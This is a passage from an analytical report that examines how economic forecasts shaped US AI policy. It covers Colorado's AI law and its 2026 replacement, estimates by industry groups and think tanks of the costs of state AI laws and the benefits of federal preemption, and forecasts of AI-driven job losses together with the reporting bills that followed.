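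Later research supports the general finding. The published version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, again found fewer and smaller deals, especially for newer firms and those that rely on data or sell to consumers. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) also compared industries that use more data with those that use less. After GDPR, funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2% in the European industries that use more data, relative to the others.

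These declines are relative to the United States, however. If an American investor funds a firm in Boston instead of one in Berlin, the comparison counts the shift twice, as a loss for Europe and a gain for the United States. Total investment in Europe may therefore have fallen by less than the full percentage.

Differences between GDPR and SB 24-205 also make it hard to predict the effects of one from the other. GDPR governs almost every organisation that handles personal data in the EU, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, while Colorado's law covered AI in eight kinds of decision. Colorado's law also protected the state's residents wherever the company was based, so a start-up that moved to Texas would still have had to comply unless it gave up its Colorado customers. But investors can move money between American states more easily than across the Atlantic, and might have preferred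 to avoid a state with an unfamiliar law. The 17% is the lowest of the European estimates, but it is not a minimum for Colorado, where the effect could have been larger than in Europe or close to zero.

The published GDPR study also found much smaller effects between the law's adoption in 2016 and its start in 2018 than afterward. SB 24-205 never took effect, so if investors in Colorado behaved similarly, most of the damage would not have occurred.

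### Two years of attempts to change the law

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Governor Jared Polis to veto the bill on 7 May 2024, complaining that legislators had rushed it through without adequately assessing its effects on businesses and consumers. Polis, a Democrat, signed it ten days later but urged legislators to "significantly improve" it, according to The National Law Review. He objected to its "complex compliance regime", the law firm Littler reported. In June 2024, Polis, the attorney general and the law's sponsors called for revisions.

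Legislators returned in January 2025 intending to amend the law. KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers leave Capitol with the clock still ticking on AI law* (2025) reported that they left in May without amending or delaying it. The law was therefore still due to take effect on 1 February 2026. Polis then called a special session for August, mainly to deal with a budget shortfall of about $1 billion, and put the AI law on the agenda.

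*Colorado's AI Act* (Simon, 2025) reports that legislators then introduced four competing bills. More than 100 companies and organisations hired about 150 lobbyists to influence the one sponsored by Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader, who had helped write the original law. Rodriguez wanted to replace the law with a simpler one based on disclosure. By the evening of 24 August, leading Democrats thought they had a deal, which included a three-month delay. The deal collapsed over whether a developer and a deployer should each be liable for all the harm their system caused. Rodriguez then cut his thirteen-page bill to a single change, which moved the law's start date to 30 June 2026.

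In October 2025 Polis set up a working group, on the recommendation of the Colorado Chamber. The group, which included businesses and consumer advocates, published a draft in March 2026. In April xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to overturn the 2024 law, arguing that it violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection. The US Justice Department joined the case, and the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed to suspend enforcement.

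Legislators introduced Senate Bill 26-189 in the last days of the 2026 session and adopted the working group's draft almost word for word, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026). Polis signed it on 14 May. The new law, which mostly takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the duty of reasonable care, the impact assessments and the risk management programmes. Businesses must still tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them. After an unfavourable decision, people can correct wrong data and ask for a human review.

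### Looking for the forecast in the decision

The study is hard to find in what lawmakers said. In Simon's account of the special session, they argue about liability and disclosure, and nobody cites a forecast of job losses. The Colorado Technology Association welcomed the delay as a chance to "safeguard jobs", but its chief executive gave no number in the statement that Simon quotes. The Senate's Republican leader, Lisa Frizell, came closest to the institute's argument in CBS News' *Colorado lawmakers pass new AI Act after years-long battle* (2026). Frizell said the 2024 law would have a "chilling effect" on attracting technology companies and had already driven some away, but cited no estimate. The study may still have had some influence, because lobbyists may have used it in private and the working group held some of its meetings in private.

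Polis's doubts better explain why Colorado kept returning to the law. He had expressed them fifteen months before the study appeared, and he later supported a ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). His doubts also gave the law's opponents an argument. On the first day of the special session, Americans for Tax Reform's *Colorado Lawmakers Admit They Were Wrong on AI* used his signing statement against the law. Criticism from the Democrat who signed the law was probably more persuasive than a free-market think tank's model.

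Rodriguez blamed lobbying for the law's failure. Colorado Newsline's *'Massive amounts of money' doomed Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026) reports that he told a Senate committee the money spent on the issue could have built a new wing at the Capitol. The presence of 150 lobbyists at the special session supports his account, although as the law's author he had an obvious reason to blame outsiders. Lobbying does not fully explain the outcome, because it had secured only a delay in August 2025, and a working group member from the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative defended the 2026 compromise alongside Furman.

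Federal pressure grew between those two decisions. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, and Rodriguez told the committee that the new bill was a response to the administration's different direction on AI. The working group had published its draft before xAI sued, so the lawsuit cannot explain what was in the bill. But the lawsuit made keeping the old law less attractive, since the state had already agreed not to enforce it. EPIC noted that the new law removed many of the provisions xAI was challenging.

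The text of SB 26-189 also shows little sign of the study's influence. The law drops impact assessments and risk programmes, a change that would lower compliance costs under almost any estimate, and Polis had complained about such requirements in 2024. It also covers banks and credit unions that the old law exempted, according to Goodwin. Legislators who believed that AI regulation would eliminate nearly 10,000 jobs through its effect on finance would have been unlikely to extend even a lighter law to more of the industry. The study may have made delay easier to defend, but the reasons for changing the law predated the study.

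The US Chamber of Commerce later extrapolated from the study to the whole country. In June 2026, a month after the law's repeal, *Colorado's AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026), an opinion piece in The Colorado Sun, repeated that the law had put 30,000 jobs and $5.5 billion of GDP at risk "by one estimate". It also linked the law to a "tech-exodus", citing research by the Colorado Chamber's foundation. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce (2026) had counted nearly 100 companies moving to other states since 2019, five years before the law passed, and named taxes and a shortage of talent among the causes.

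## The campaign to override US state AI laws

Colorado's law is one of many that American states have passed on AI, and business groups have asked Congress to override them. This is called preemption, in which a higher level of government cancels a lower one's laws or bars it from making them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but in July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. Supporters tried again with that year's defence bill and failed. A trade association estimated that preemption would be worth $600 billion to the federal government by 2035. The US Chamber of Commerce warned that laws like Colorado's could result in 713,000 fewer jobs, and a Florida think tank estimated that strict AI rules in Florida would cost $38 billion a year.

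### How CCIA reached $600 billion

The $600 billion figure comes from *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), a Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) post by its chief economist, Trevor Wagener. The association lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive.

Wagener began with a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the group expects AI to raise US productivity and GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and by nearly 3% by 2055. Wagener spread the 1.5% over ten equal annual steps, so that GDP is 0.15% higher in 2026, 0.3% higher in 2027 and 1.5% higher in 2035. Applied to official GDP projections, these percentages give $47 billion of extra output in 2026 and $659 billion in 2035, or about $3.24 trillion over the ten years.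 Federal taxes have averaged 17.3% of GDP, and at that rate the extra output would yield $561 billion in revenue, more than half of it in the last three years.

The other $39 billion is a saving on government contracts. The federal government spends about $126 billion a year on professional services such as consulting and accounting, or roughly $1.3 trillion over a decade. The association's own research had found that workers using AI were 15% more productive. Wagener assumed that uniform rules would raise AI use at these contractors by 20%, multiplied the two percentages to get a 3% productivity gain, and assumed that competition would pass the whole gain on to the government in lower prices. But a 3% gain requires another fifth of all the contractors' workers to start using AI. If half of them already use it, a 20% increase adds only a tenth of the workforce, and the saving falls to about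 $20 billion.

### Crediting all of AI's gain to preemption

Penn Wharton forecast AI's whole effect on the economy, and CCIA credited all of it to preemption. CCIA's table compares baseline GDP with GDP "With Federal Preemption", and the difference is the full 1.5%. This assumes that AI would add nothing to the economy before 2035 if states keep their laws. That assumption contradicts CCIA's own finding that workers gained 15% from AI in a year when, by its count, states passed 131 AI laws. Penn Wharton also published its forecast in September 2025, two months after the Senate rejected the moratorium.

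Wagener explained how state laws could slow adoption. Software vendors would spend time on features for particular states, each state would become a smaller market, and the risk of lawsuits could deter insurers and customers. Wagener argued that most of the gains would come after 2035 without preemption. These effects are plausible, but the post doesn't estimate their size, and its claim implies that some of the gains would come by then even without preemption. Other obstacles would remain even if Congress overrode the state laws. In testimony to Congress's Joint Economic Committee, Rinehart expected transition costs and similar frictions to slow AI's spread.

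The table below recalculates the gain to the Treasury if preemption accounts for a smaller share of AI's effect.

| Share of AI's gain due to preemption | Extra tax by 2035 | Total with $39 billion of contract savings |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (CCIA) | $561 billion | $600 billion |
| 20% | $112 billion | $151 billion |
| 5% | $28 billion | $67 billion |

No evidence supports either of the lower shares, but 20% is close to Wagener's assumption that uniform rules would raise contractors' use of AI by a fifth. Using the same assumption for tax revenue would have cut the total by three-quarters. Wagener called the estimate conservative because it used the lowest of four growth forecasts, the highest of which was eight times as large. Using the lowest forecast does not make up for the attribution error, which inflates the tax figure twentyfold if the true share is 5%.

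The post suggested that $600 billion could pay for a $2,500 cheque to every adult citizen. With a 20% share the cheque would be about $630, and with a 5% share about $280. Even under the original figures, the extra revenue in 2030 would be $47 billion, about 2% of the $2.2 trillion deficit that the Congressional Budget Office expects that year, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). AI could also shift income from wages to profits, which the federal government taxes more lightly, so it might collect less than the usual 17.3% of the extra output.

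### Why the estimate doubled in six months

Days after the House passed the moratorium, the association had published a smaller estimate. CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) put the benefit at up to $269 billion over ten years, with $65 billion from contract savings and $204 billion from tax. Contract savings were lower in the November estimate, at $39 billion, because Wagener replaced a 25% productivity gain, taken from research papers, with the association's own figure of 15%. Both estimates were based on $1.3 trillion of contracts and a 20% rise in AI use.

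The tax figure nearly tripled, even though the growth forecast behind it was much lower. In May, Wagener used a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI would add 0.4 percentage points a year to growth. This was worth $120 billion in the first year, and Wagener counted the same $120 billion in each of the ten years. But an economy that grows 0.4 points faster every year is about 4% larger after a decade. In November, Wagener correctly let the gain accumulate, so only 0.15 points a year produced far more extra output than the May estimate. The same correction in May would have given about $1.1 trillion in tax. Both versions also mistakenly credit the entire gain to preemption, and letting the gain accumulate made that error larger.

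The association may have estimated tax revenue because the moratorium was part of a budget bill. Under the Senate's special procedure for such bills, senators can strike a provision if its effect on the budget is merely incidental. Both posts said the savings "should be counted in fiscal impact scores".

### From a Colorado study to 713,000 jobs

Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, described two attempts to extend the Common Sense Institute's Colorado study to the whole country. The Chamber used REMI, the same regional model as the institute. In the first attempt, a law like Colorado's slows small businesses' investment in AI by 0.17% and eliminates 92,000 jobs. For the second, they wrote that the institute "projects a 1% decline in productivity" from the law, and calculated that such a decline nationwide could eliminate up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion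 of GDP by 2030.

The 1% fall in productivity was an assumption. Young and colleagues took it from the Florida think tank, which had also assumed it, and based the Colorado study's figure of 40,000 lost jobs on an assumed rise in costs. The word "projects" made an untested assumption look like a finding, and the Chamber then used that assumption as the starting point for a much larger estimate.

The 0.17% figure is also hard to believe. If American small businesses invested $100 billion a year in AI, 0.17% of that would be $170 million, or less than $2,000 for each of the 92,000 lost jobs. The Colorado study's lowest estimate used a 17% fall in venture capital, which is 0.17 as a decimal, so the Chamber may have mistakenly written 0.17 as 0.17%. Even 17% would be doubtful here, because venture capital for start-ups is different from what a restaurant or a dentist spends on AI.

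The Chamber modelled the same law in every state, not a patchwork of different laws, although Crenshaw and Richards presented the results under the heading "Quantifying the Patchwork's Economic Toll". If the estimate were right, Congress would do equal damage by making Colorado's law national. Modelling a uniform law may also be why the Chamber's figure is lower than scaling up the Colorado estimate would suggest. Colorado produces about 1.8% of US output, so 40,000 jobs there would correspond to about 2.2 million nationally. But in REMI, Colorado loses business to states with lower costs, and that loss largely disappears when every state has the same rules.

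The Chamber had better evidence that inconsistent laws worry small businesses. In its survey, 65% of them were concerned about litigation and compliance costs from conflicting state and local laws, and a third said they would use AI less if they faced rules like those in Colorado and California.

### Florida's $38 billion

The Florida estimate comes from *The $38 Billion Mistake*, Longe's policy brief for the James Madison Institute. Longe used OG-USA, an open-source model of the American economy, and assumed that strict AI rules would make businesses 1% less efficient and workers less productive, especially high earners, who rely more on AI. In the model, these changes lower Florida's GDP by an average of 1.9% between 2026 and 2035, or $38 billion a year. The state also has about 54,000 fewer jobs, and wages are 1.4% lower.

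These assumptions, which Longe called conservative, do not fit the forecast that CCIA used. Under them, Florida's GDP falls by 1.9% in 2026, the first year. In CCIA's table, AI raises national GDP by only 0.15% that year and by 1.5% in 2035. Florida would therefore lose a larger share of its GDP from regulating AI than the country is expected to gain from AI at any point in the decade. Even rules that prevented all use of AI could not cause a loss that large unless complying with them was itself enormously expensive. The Florida rules that Longe mentions were much milder. One bill would have required generative AI tools to provide data on where digital content came from.

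The brief also misstates its results. Longe writes that the fall in wages "would compound over time", but in the table wages are 1.3% below the baseline in 2026 and 1.6% below it in 2035. If a 1.4% decline compounded every year, wages would be about 13% lower by 2035. Florida also would not lose another 54,000 jobs each year, since the gap in employment shrinks from 64,100 to 47,500 over the decade.

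### Where the figures appeared

The $600 billion estimate spread quickly in the business press. CFO Dive reported the split between tax and contract savings, but not that the growth forecast covered all of AI's effects. S&P Global (2025) described the estimate as the saving from "a 10-year pause", although the November post had set no such time limit. In a later article against Colorado's law, the James Madison Institute said that similar rules would cost Florida $38 billion but didn't mention that the loss was annual, which made its own figure look smaller.

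The figures were less prominent in Congress. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued for preemption at a House Judiciary Committee hearing in September 2025 (*AI at a Crossroads*, 2025). Neither gave an estimate of jobs or GDP in his opening statement, and there is none in the main text of Thierer's written testimony (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, 2025). Asked about new companies, Frazier cited research showing that changing a privacy policy might cost a small firm $6,000 in legal fees, an amount that can be checked against an invoice.

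Business groups also relied mainly on arguments about uncertainty. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and dozens of other associations wrote to the Senate about compliance and litigation costs in June 2025, two months before the Colorado study appeared. In January 2026, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026) opened with the need for a "single, predictable standard". The Chamber drew on its survey when it testified to a House subcommittee in June 2026, according to TechInformed's *Fragmented AI and privacy rules may slow small business AI adoption*.

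The clearest official use of a forecast was in a February 2026 letter to the Commerce Secretary from Evans, a Republican congressman from Colorado, and a colleague from New York (Evans, 2026). They asked the department to include Colorado's AI law in a review of burdensome state laws, and repeated the claim that the law could mean 40,000 fewer jobs "according to one estimate". They first gave other reasons, including Governor Polis's reservations and the legislature's decision to delay the law.

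### The Senate vote and the defence bill

Supporters of preemption settled on the policy before they had economic estimates. Thierer published a proposal for a moratorium in May 2024, a year before CCIA's first estimate and fifteen months before the Colorado study. The House also passed its moratorium before CCIA estimated what it would be worth.

The Senate rejected the measure five weeks after that estimate appeared. State lawmakers and attorneys general from both parties had campaigned against it, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025). Seventeen Republican governors had also written to congressional leaders to oppose it. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had asked for changes to his own state's AI law but still objected to a broad federal moratorium in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE*.

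On 18 November 2025 President Trump asked Congress to put preemption in the annual defence bill or pass it separately. Crenshaw and Richards's article appeared the same day, and CCIA published its $600 billion forecast ten days later. Congress left preemption out of the final defence bill. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, had called preemption "a subsidy to Big Tech" that would stop states from protecting children and controlling data centres' use of power and water. A forecast of higher tax revenue does not address that objection, and may strengthen it when it comes from the technology companies' own association.

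### The executive order and the missing review

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones. The order also threatened states' access to broadband funding, which Baker Botts' *March 2026* puts at about $21 billion. It could not itself repeal state laws, which stay in force unless a court or Congress overrides them, as ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) explains.

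The Commerce review was due by 11 March 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*. It was probably at least six weeks late. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on 24 April that the department had not completed or announced it. AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* says instead that the department published the review on 11 March and named laws in Colorado and California. Axios is more credible here because its reporters had contacted the agencies, and a White House official promised more progress in the coming weeks instead of pointing to a finished review. The wiki's publication date is also the same as the deadline, which suggests that someone confused the two.

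The delay held up the rest of the plan. The Justice Department's task force, set up in January, filed no lawsuits at first, partly because Commerce was supposed to identify the laws to challenge, according to JD Supra's *March 2026*. In April the Justice Department joined xAI's case against Colorado anyway, on constitutional grounds that did not depend on a forecast of lost jobs.

### The case for uniform rules

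At the House hearing, Frazier argued that states should be able to regulate how people use AI within their borders, but should leave regulation of its development to the federal government. A developer trains an advanced model once, at great expense, and sells it everywhere. Frazier argued that if California regulates training, it therefore also decides what Texans can use, although Texans cannot vote in California. Training a second model to suit one state, he said, would be "a billion dollar undertaking".

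Thierer added that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified information needed to judge national security risks. States also define terms such as "high risk" differently, which is hardest on small companies without lawyers. Preemption would not be new, since Congress set national rules for the internet in the 1990s and federal regulators overrode local rules on mobile antennas in 2018. Among Democrats, Polis endorsed a moratorium, and the governors of Connecticut and New York worried publicly about a patchwork of state laws.

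This case contains two complaints that are hard to reconcile. Thierer and the Chamber both say that national companies end up following the strictest state's rules everywhere. If they do, they face one demanding standard, and the question is whether California should set it. CCIA's estimate is instead based on companies paying for up to 50 separate compliance programmes. The number of bills does not show how often that happens, because many cover separate subjects, such as deepfakes or chatbots, and do not conflict.

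Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University, replied at the House Judiciary Committee hearing that states had written many of the rules that made people willing to shop online, including laws on data breaches and privacy policies. He added that a vague federal ban would give companies a new defence in almost any lawsuit over AI. The Democratic congressman Jamie Raskin pointed out that Congress had not abolished state laws on child labour or pollution before passing its own, and Richards could think of no case in which it had abolished state laws first. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, a reply to Frazier and Thierer published by the New York State Senate, argued that the real choice was between state laws and almost no law, and criticised the two for not trying to estimate what regulation would cost. Branch (2025), testifying for the consumer group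 Public Citizen, said that delaying safeguards for earlier technologies had increased harm and reduced trust.

Darrell Issa, the Republican who chaired the House hearing, agreed that preemption without a replacement "would not be well received". Frazier's argument is strongest for the training of advanced models, where one state's rules can affect the whole country. It is weaker for uses such as hiring and tenant screening, since employers and landlords already follow laws that vary by state.

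### Narrower proposals in 2026

Later proposals moved towards Frazier's distinction. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft bill that would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. CCIA and the Chamber had blamed state laws mainly for discouraging businesses from using AI, but the draft would leave many of those laws in place because it covers only model development. This suggests that the $600 billion estimate had not persuaded Congress.

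Meanwhile, the states themselves had become more cautious about regulating AI. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported that governors had vetoed or otherwise blocked several broad bills as too onerous for the industry, and that legislators were now proposing narrower ones on chatbots, employment and catastrophic risk. Industry's warnings about cost may have had more influence on these governors than on Congress, though Polis had doubted Colorado's law well before the 40,000-job forecast appeared.

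According to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November 2026, after candidates from both parties campaigned on concerns about AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals that members had put forward by early December: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None has become law, and none would override stronger state laws, so a company could still face stricter rules in California than in Texas.

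## AI companies' warnings of job losses and the bills that followed

In May 2025, the month the House voted to stop states from regulating AI, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years. His forecast supported the case for more government action. A senator repeated the unemployment range when introducing a bill to make companies report AI-related job cuts. Senate staff also cited the forecast to support their own estimate of nearly 100 million lost jobs, which they produced by questioning ChatGPT. The bill was still in committee in June 2026. Researchers have so far found only small effects of AI on employment.

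### What Amodei forecast

Amodei made the forecast in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, published on 28 May 2025. The reporters paraphrased him as saying AI could "wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and push unemployment to 10–20% in "one to five years". He expected companies to move quickly from using AI to help staff to using it to replace them. The article contains no calculation, definition of an entry-level job or probability.

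US unemployment was then about 4.2%, so the forecast implied roughly 10 to 27 million more people out of work. Anthropic has since estimated that knowledge workers make up 62% of the workforce. If a fifth of them held entry-level jobs, and half of that fifth lost their jobs and found no other work, unemployment would reach a little over 10%. For it to reach 20% this way, half of all knowledge jobs would have to be entry-level. The top of the range therefore seems to depend on senior staff losing jobs too, or on a recession following.

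Amodei wanted the government to warn workers and start debating remedies. He suggested a "token tax" of perhaps 3% of the revenue AI companies earn when people use their models, and acknowledged that the tax would be against his own economic interest.

Other executives were more optimistic in public. Before Amodei's forecast, Sam Altman of OpenAI had argued in a 2024 essay that a lamplighter would find today's prosperity unimaginable. In June 2025, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes AI chips, said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. He also suggested that Amodei wanted Anthropic to be the only company building AI, which Anthropic denied. Axios reported that other leading AI executives had privately expressed the same fear as Amodei, so executives may disagree less than they appear to in public.

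Amodei's emphasis has also changed, according to *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he said that if AI did 90% of a job, people could concentrate on the other 10% and produce far more. In June he said lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology. These statements are compatible if AI eventually does the last 10% too, but he gave no date for that.

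### The 47% figure from 2013

The Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne published an earlier warning, along with their method, in *The Future of Employment* (2013). They estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. With machine-learning researchers, they read descriptions of 70 occupations and labelled each one automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model on those labels, using nine ratings of how much an occupation required abilities that machines lacked, such as persuasion, originality and dexterity. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of automation, and they counted every job in an occupation above 70% as high-risk.

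The 47% figure therefore depends on 70 human judgements and a chosen threshold. It measures only what machines might become able to do. Frey and Osborne said they were not estimating how many jobs would disappear, which would depend on wages, regulation and other factors.

In a 2016 study for the OECD, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn estimated that 9% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, compared with Frey and Osborne's 47%. They objected that people with the same job title do different work. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance of automation, but in a survey of workers, only about a quarter of these clerks worked without any group work or face-to-face contact. Arntz and her colleagues estimated how Frey and Osborne's scores related to the tasks and characteristics that individual workers reported, and used that relationship to rescore each worker.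 This moved many scores towards the middle and below the 70% threshold for high risk. A job that falls from 75% to 65% drops out of the high-risk group even though its estimated risk has barely changed, so the gap between 47% and 9% exaggerates the disagreement.

Governments used both estimates. In December 2016 the Obama White House said that 9% to 47% of jobs could be under threat over the next decade or so. It recommended more education, training and support for workers, which would have been reasonable at either end of the range. Germany's labour ministry paid for a study that applied both methods to the German workforce and found 42% of jobs at risk by occupation and 12% by task. Britain's statistics office later chose the task-based approach and classed 7.4% of jobs in England as high-risk.

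### How Senate staff reached 97 million jobs

Senator Bernie Sanders, the senior minority member of the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee, released a much larger estimate on 6 October 2025. His staff's report, *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (Senate HELP Committee minority staff, 2025), forecast that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs, nearly two-thirds of the total, in ten years.

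The staff gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, 15,638 task descriptions covering 774 occupations. They asked it whether, within ten years, AI or machines could automate each task fully, partly, with human help, or not at all. They combined the answers into a score for each occupation, counting core tasks twice as much as supplementary ones. They then converted each score into a percentage of workers displaced and multiplied it by the number of people in that occupation.

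Like the ratings that the Tony Blair Institute obtained from GPT-4, these scores measure only exposure, and the Senate staff did not explain how they used them to estimate the number of displaced workers. They estimated that 64% of accountants would lose their jobs. For that to happen, employers would have to find AI worth paying for and reorganise the remaining work around about a third of the staff, and demand for accounting would have to grow little as it became cheaper. The staff did not model any of these steps or the creation of new jobs.

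The estimate also depends heavily on robots. Nine of the 20 occupations with the largest projected losses involve mainly physical work, and they account for 15 million of the 32 million jobs lost in that group. Under the forecast, 81% of people who move freight and stock by hand would lose their jobs, as would 61% of janitors. Better chatbots alone would not cause these losses. Amodei's warning, which the staff cited twice, was about office work.

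Some of the other evidence was weaker than it looked. The staff wrote that Goldman Sachs had predicted the "loss" of 300 million jobs worldwide, but the bank had said that AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation. They also cited McKinsey's 2023 estimate that technology could automate activities taking up 60–70% of employees' time. McKinsey itself does not expect employment to collapse. In its recent study *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) say the US could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces, although about 11 million workers may need to change occupation.

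Senate HELP Committee minority staff acknowledged that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and called their result one potential future. Sanders was less cautious in a statement reposted by Information for Practice, where he described the 97 million figure as a finding and feared it might be "an underestimate".

The report called for a 32-hour working week, a tax on robots and seats for workers on company boards. Sanders had introduced a bill for a 32-hour week in March 2024, so the forecast did not lead him to that policy. As a minority report, it could not bind the committee. Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025) contrasted it with the Republican view that too much regulation could give China an advantage. One of the report's less prominent proposals, that companies should report when automation causes layoffs, had support in both parties.

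### The job-reporting bills

On 5 November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill to collect reports of AI-related job losses. In the announcement, *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025), Hawley said "experts project" that AI could drive unemployment up to 10–20% in the next five years. He did not name Amodei, and the word "experts" made one executive's judgement sound like a consensus. Warner gave no forecast, saying only that good policy starts with good data.

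The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) would require listed companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained for reasons "substantially due" to AI, and how many vacated positions they had decided not to fill. The department would publish the results and could extend the requirement to large private companies.

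Employers would have to decide for themselves what "substantially due" means. To impress investors, a company may credit AI with cuts it would have made anyway, or it may blame weak sales to avoid bad publicity. The bill sets no penalty for reporting the wrong cause. It also covers unfilled positions only if someone held them in the previous quarter, so a growing firm that would once have added 50 junior analysts and now adds none would not have to report the change.

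Hawley cited the forecast as a reason for the bill, but the case for collecting data does not depend on the forecast, since Congress would need the same data to find out that AI was destroying very few jobs. By June 2026 the bill had not moved beyond the HELP Committee, according to the page *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* on wtfvote.us, a site that tracks legislation. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in January 2027.

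Warner has since tried a gentler approach. In March 2026 he introduced a bill for a commission on how to help workers adapt. On 30 April he and the Republican Ted Budd introduced the Workforce Transparency Act, which would let companies voluntarily send the Labor Department anonymised data on which tasks people use AI for, but not on layoffs. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support it, according to *Warner, Budd Introduce Legislation to Collect Data on AI’s Impact, Guide Lawmakers* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). Making reporting voluntary probably made their support easier to win, but companies with embarrassing figures could choose not to report.

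### Anthropic's policy proposals and the economists' letter

In June 2026 Anthropic published a policy framework that ties government action to the unemployment rate and proposes different measures for three levels of disruption (Anthropic, 2026).

| Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all Americans, training grants, and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of displaced workers who take lower-paid jobs |
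| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, help for the worst-hit industries, and payments to people whose benefits have run out |
| Above historical peaks | Longer income support, with new taxes and a universal basic income as options to study |

At 10% unemployment, Anthropic would also support rules to slow how quickly firms replace workers, provided the rules applied to every firm. It asked for reporting requirements on AI companies, including itself, and on other firms, which goes further than the bill it supports, under which reporting is voluntary. Tying measures to unemployment means governments don't have to agree on a forecast first, but the unemployment rate can miss people who have stopped looking for work, so Anthropic recommended also watching wages and workforce participation.

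On 13 July more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, released an open letter saying that institutions "must act now". Executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed it, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). The letter says AI may transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time, and could cause "large-scale job displacement". It is four sentences long, gives no unemployment figure and endorses no particular law. This lack of detail helps explain how so many people could sign it, and it leaves legislators with little to vote on. But the signatures show that concern about job losses extends well beyond companies selling AI.

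### What Anthropic's economic model adds

The economic model that Anthropic released in September 2026 allows a rough check on its chief executive's forecast. In the online version, users can vary which tasks AI can do, how widely people use it, how much it does without human help, how much more productive it makes people, and how long displaced workers take to find new jobs. The model then calculates growth, wages and unemployment in 2030.

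Unemployment reaches 4.6% in the substantial scenario and about 12% in the extreme one, whose assumptions Anthropic says would probably require AI systems that improve themselves. Amodei's 10% is therefore possible in his own company's model only under those extreme assumptions, and none of the three scenarios comes near 20%. The model leaves out recessions, advanced robots and the fall in spending when many people lose their pay, all of which could make unemployment worse. Some economists who reviewed the model doubted that the most exposed occupations would shrink at all.

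Beyond unemployment, Korinek and colleagues found that in the extreme scenario, wages in office and professional work end up 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in other jobs end up 34% higher. Workers' share of national income falls from 60% to 45%, but because the economy is 32% larger, their total income hardly changes. Almost all the additional output goes to owners of capital.

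Anthropic says it will draw on the model when it funds research on helping displaced workers and proposes policies for sharing AI's gains. Its co-founder Jack Clark told NPR, in a story carried by Michigan Public, that if growth is as fast as in the extreme scenario, "policymakers should get ready to spend". But the model includes no policy responses, so it cannot show whether wage insurance would work better than retraining. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) comes closer to answering that by working out what different scenarios would mean for federal debt, taxes and support for laid-off workers.

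### What has happened to jobs so far

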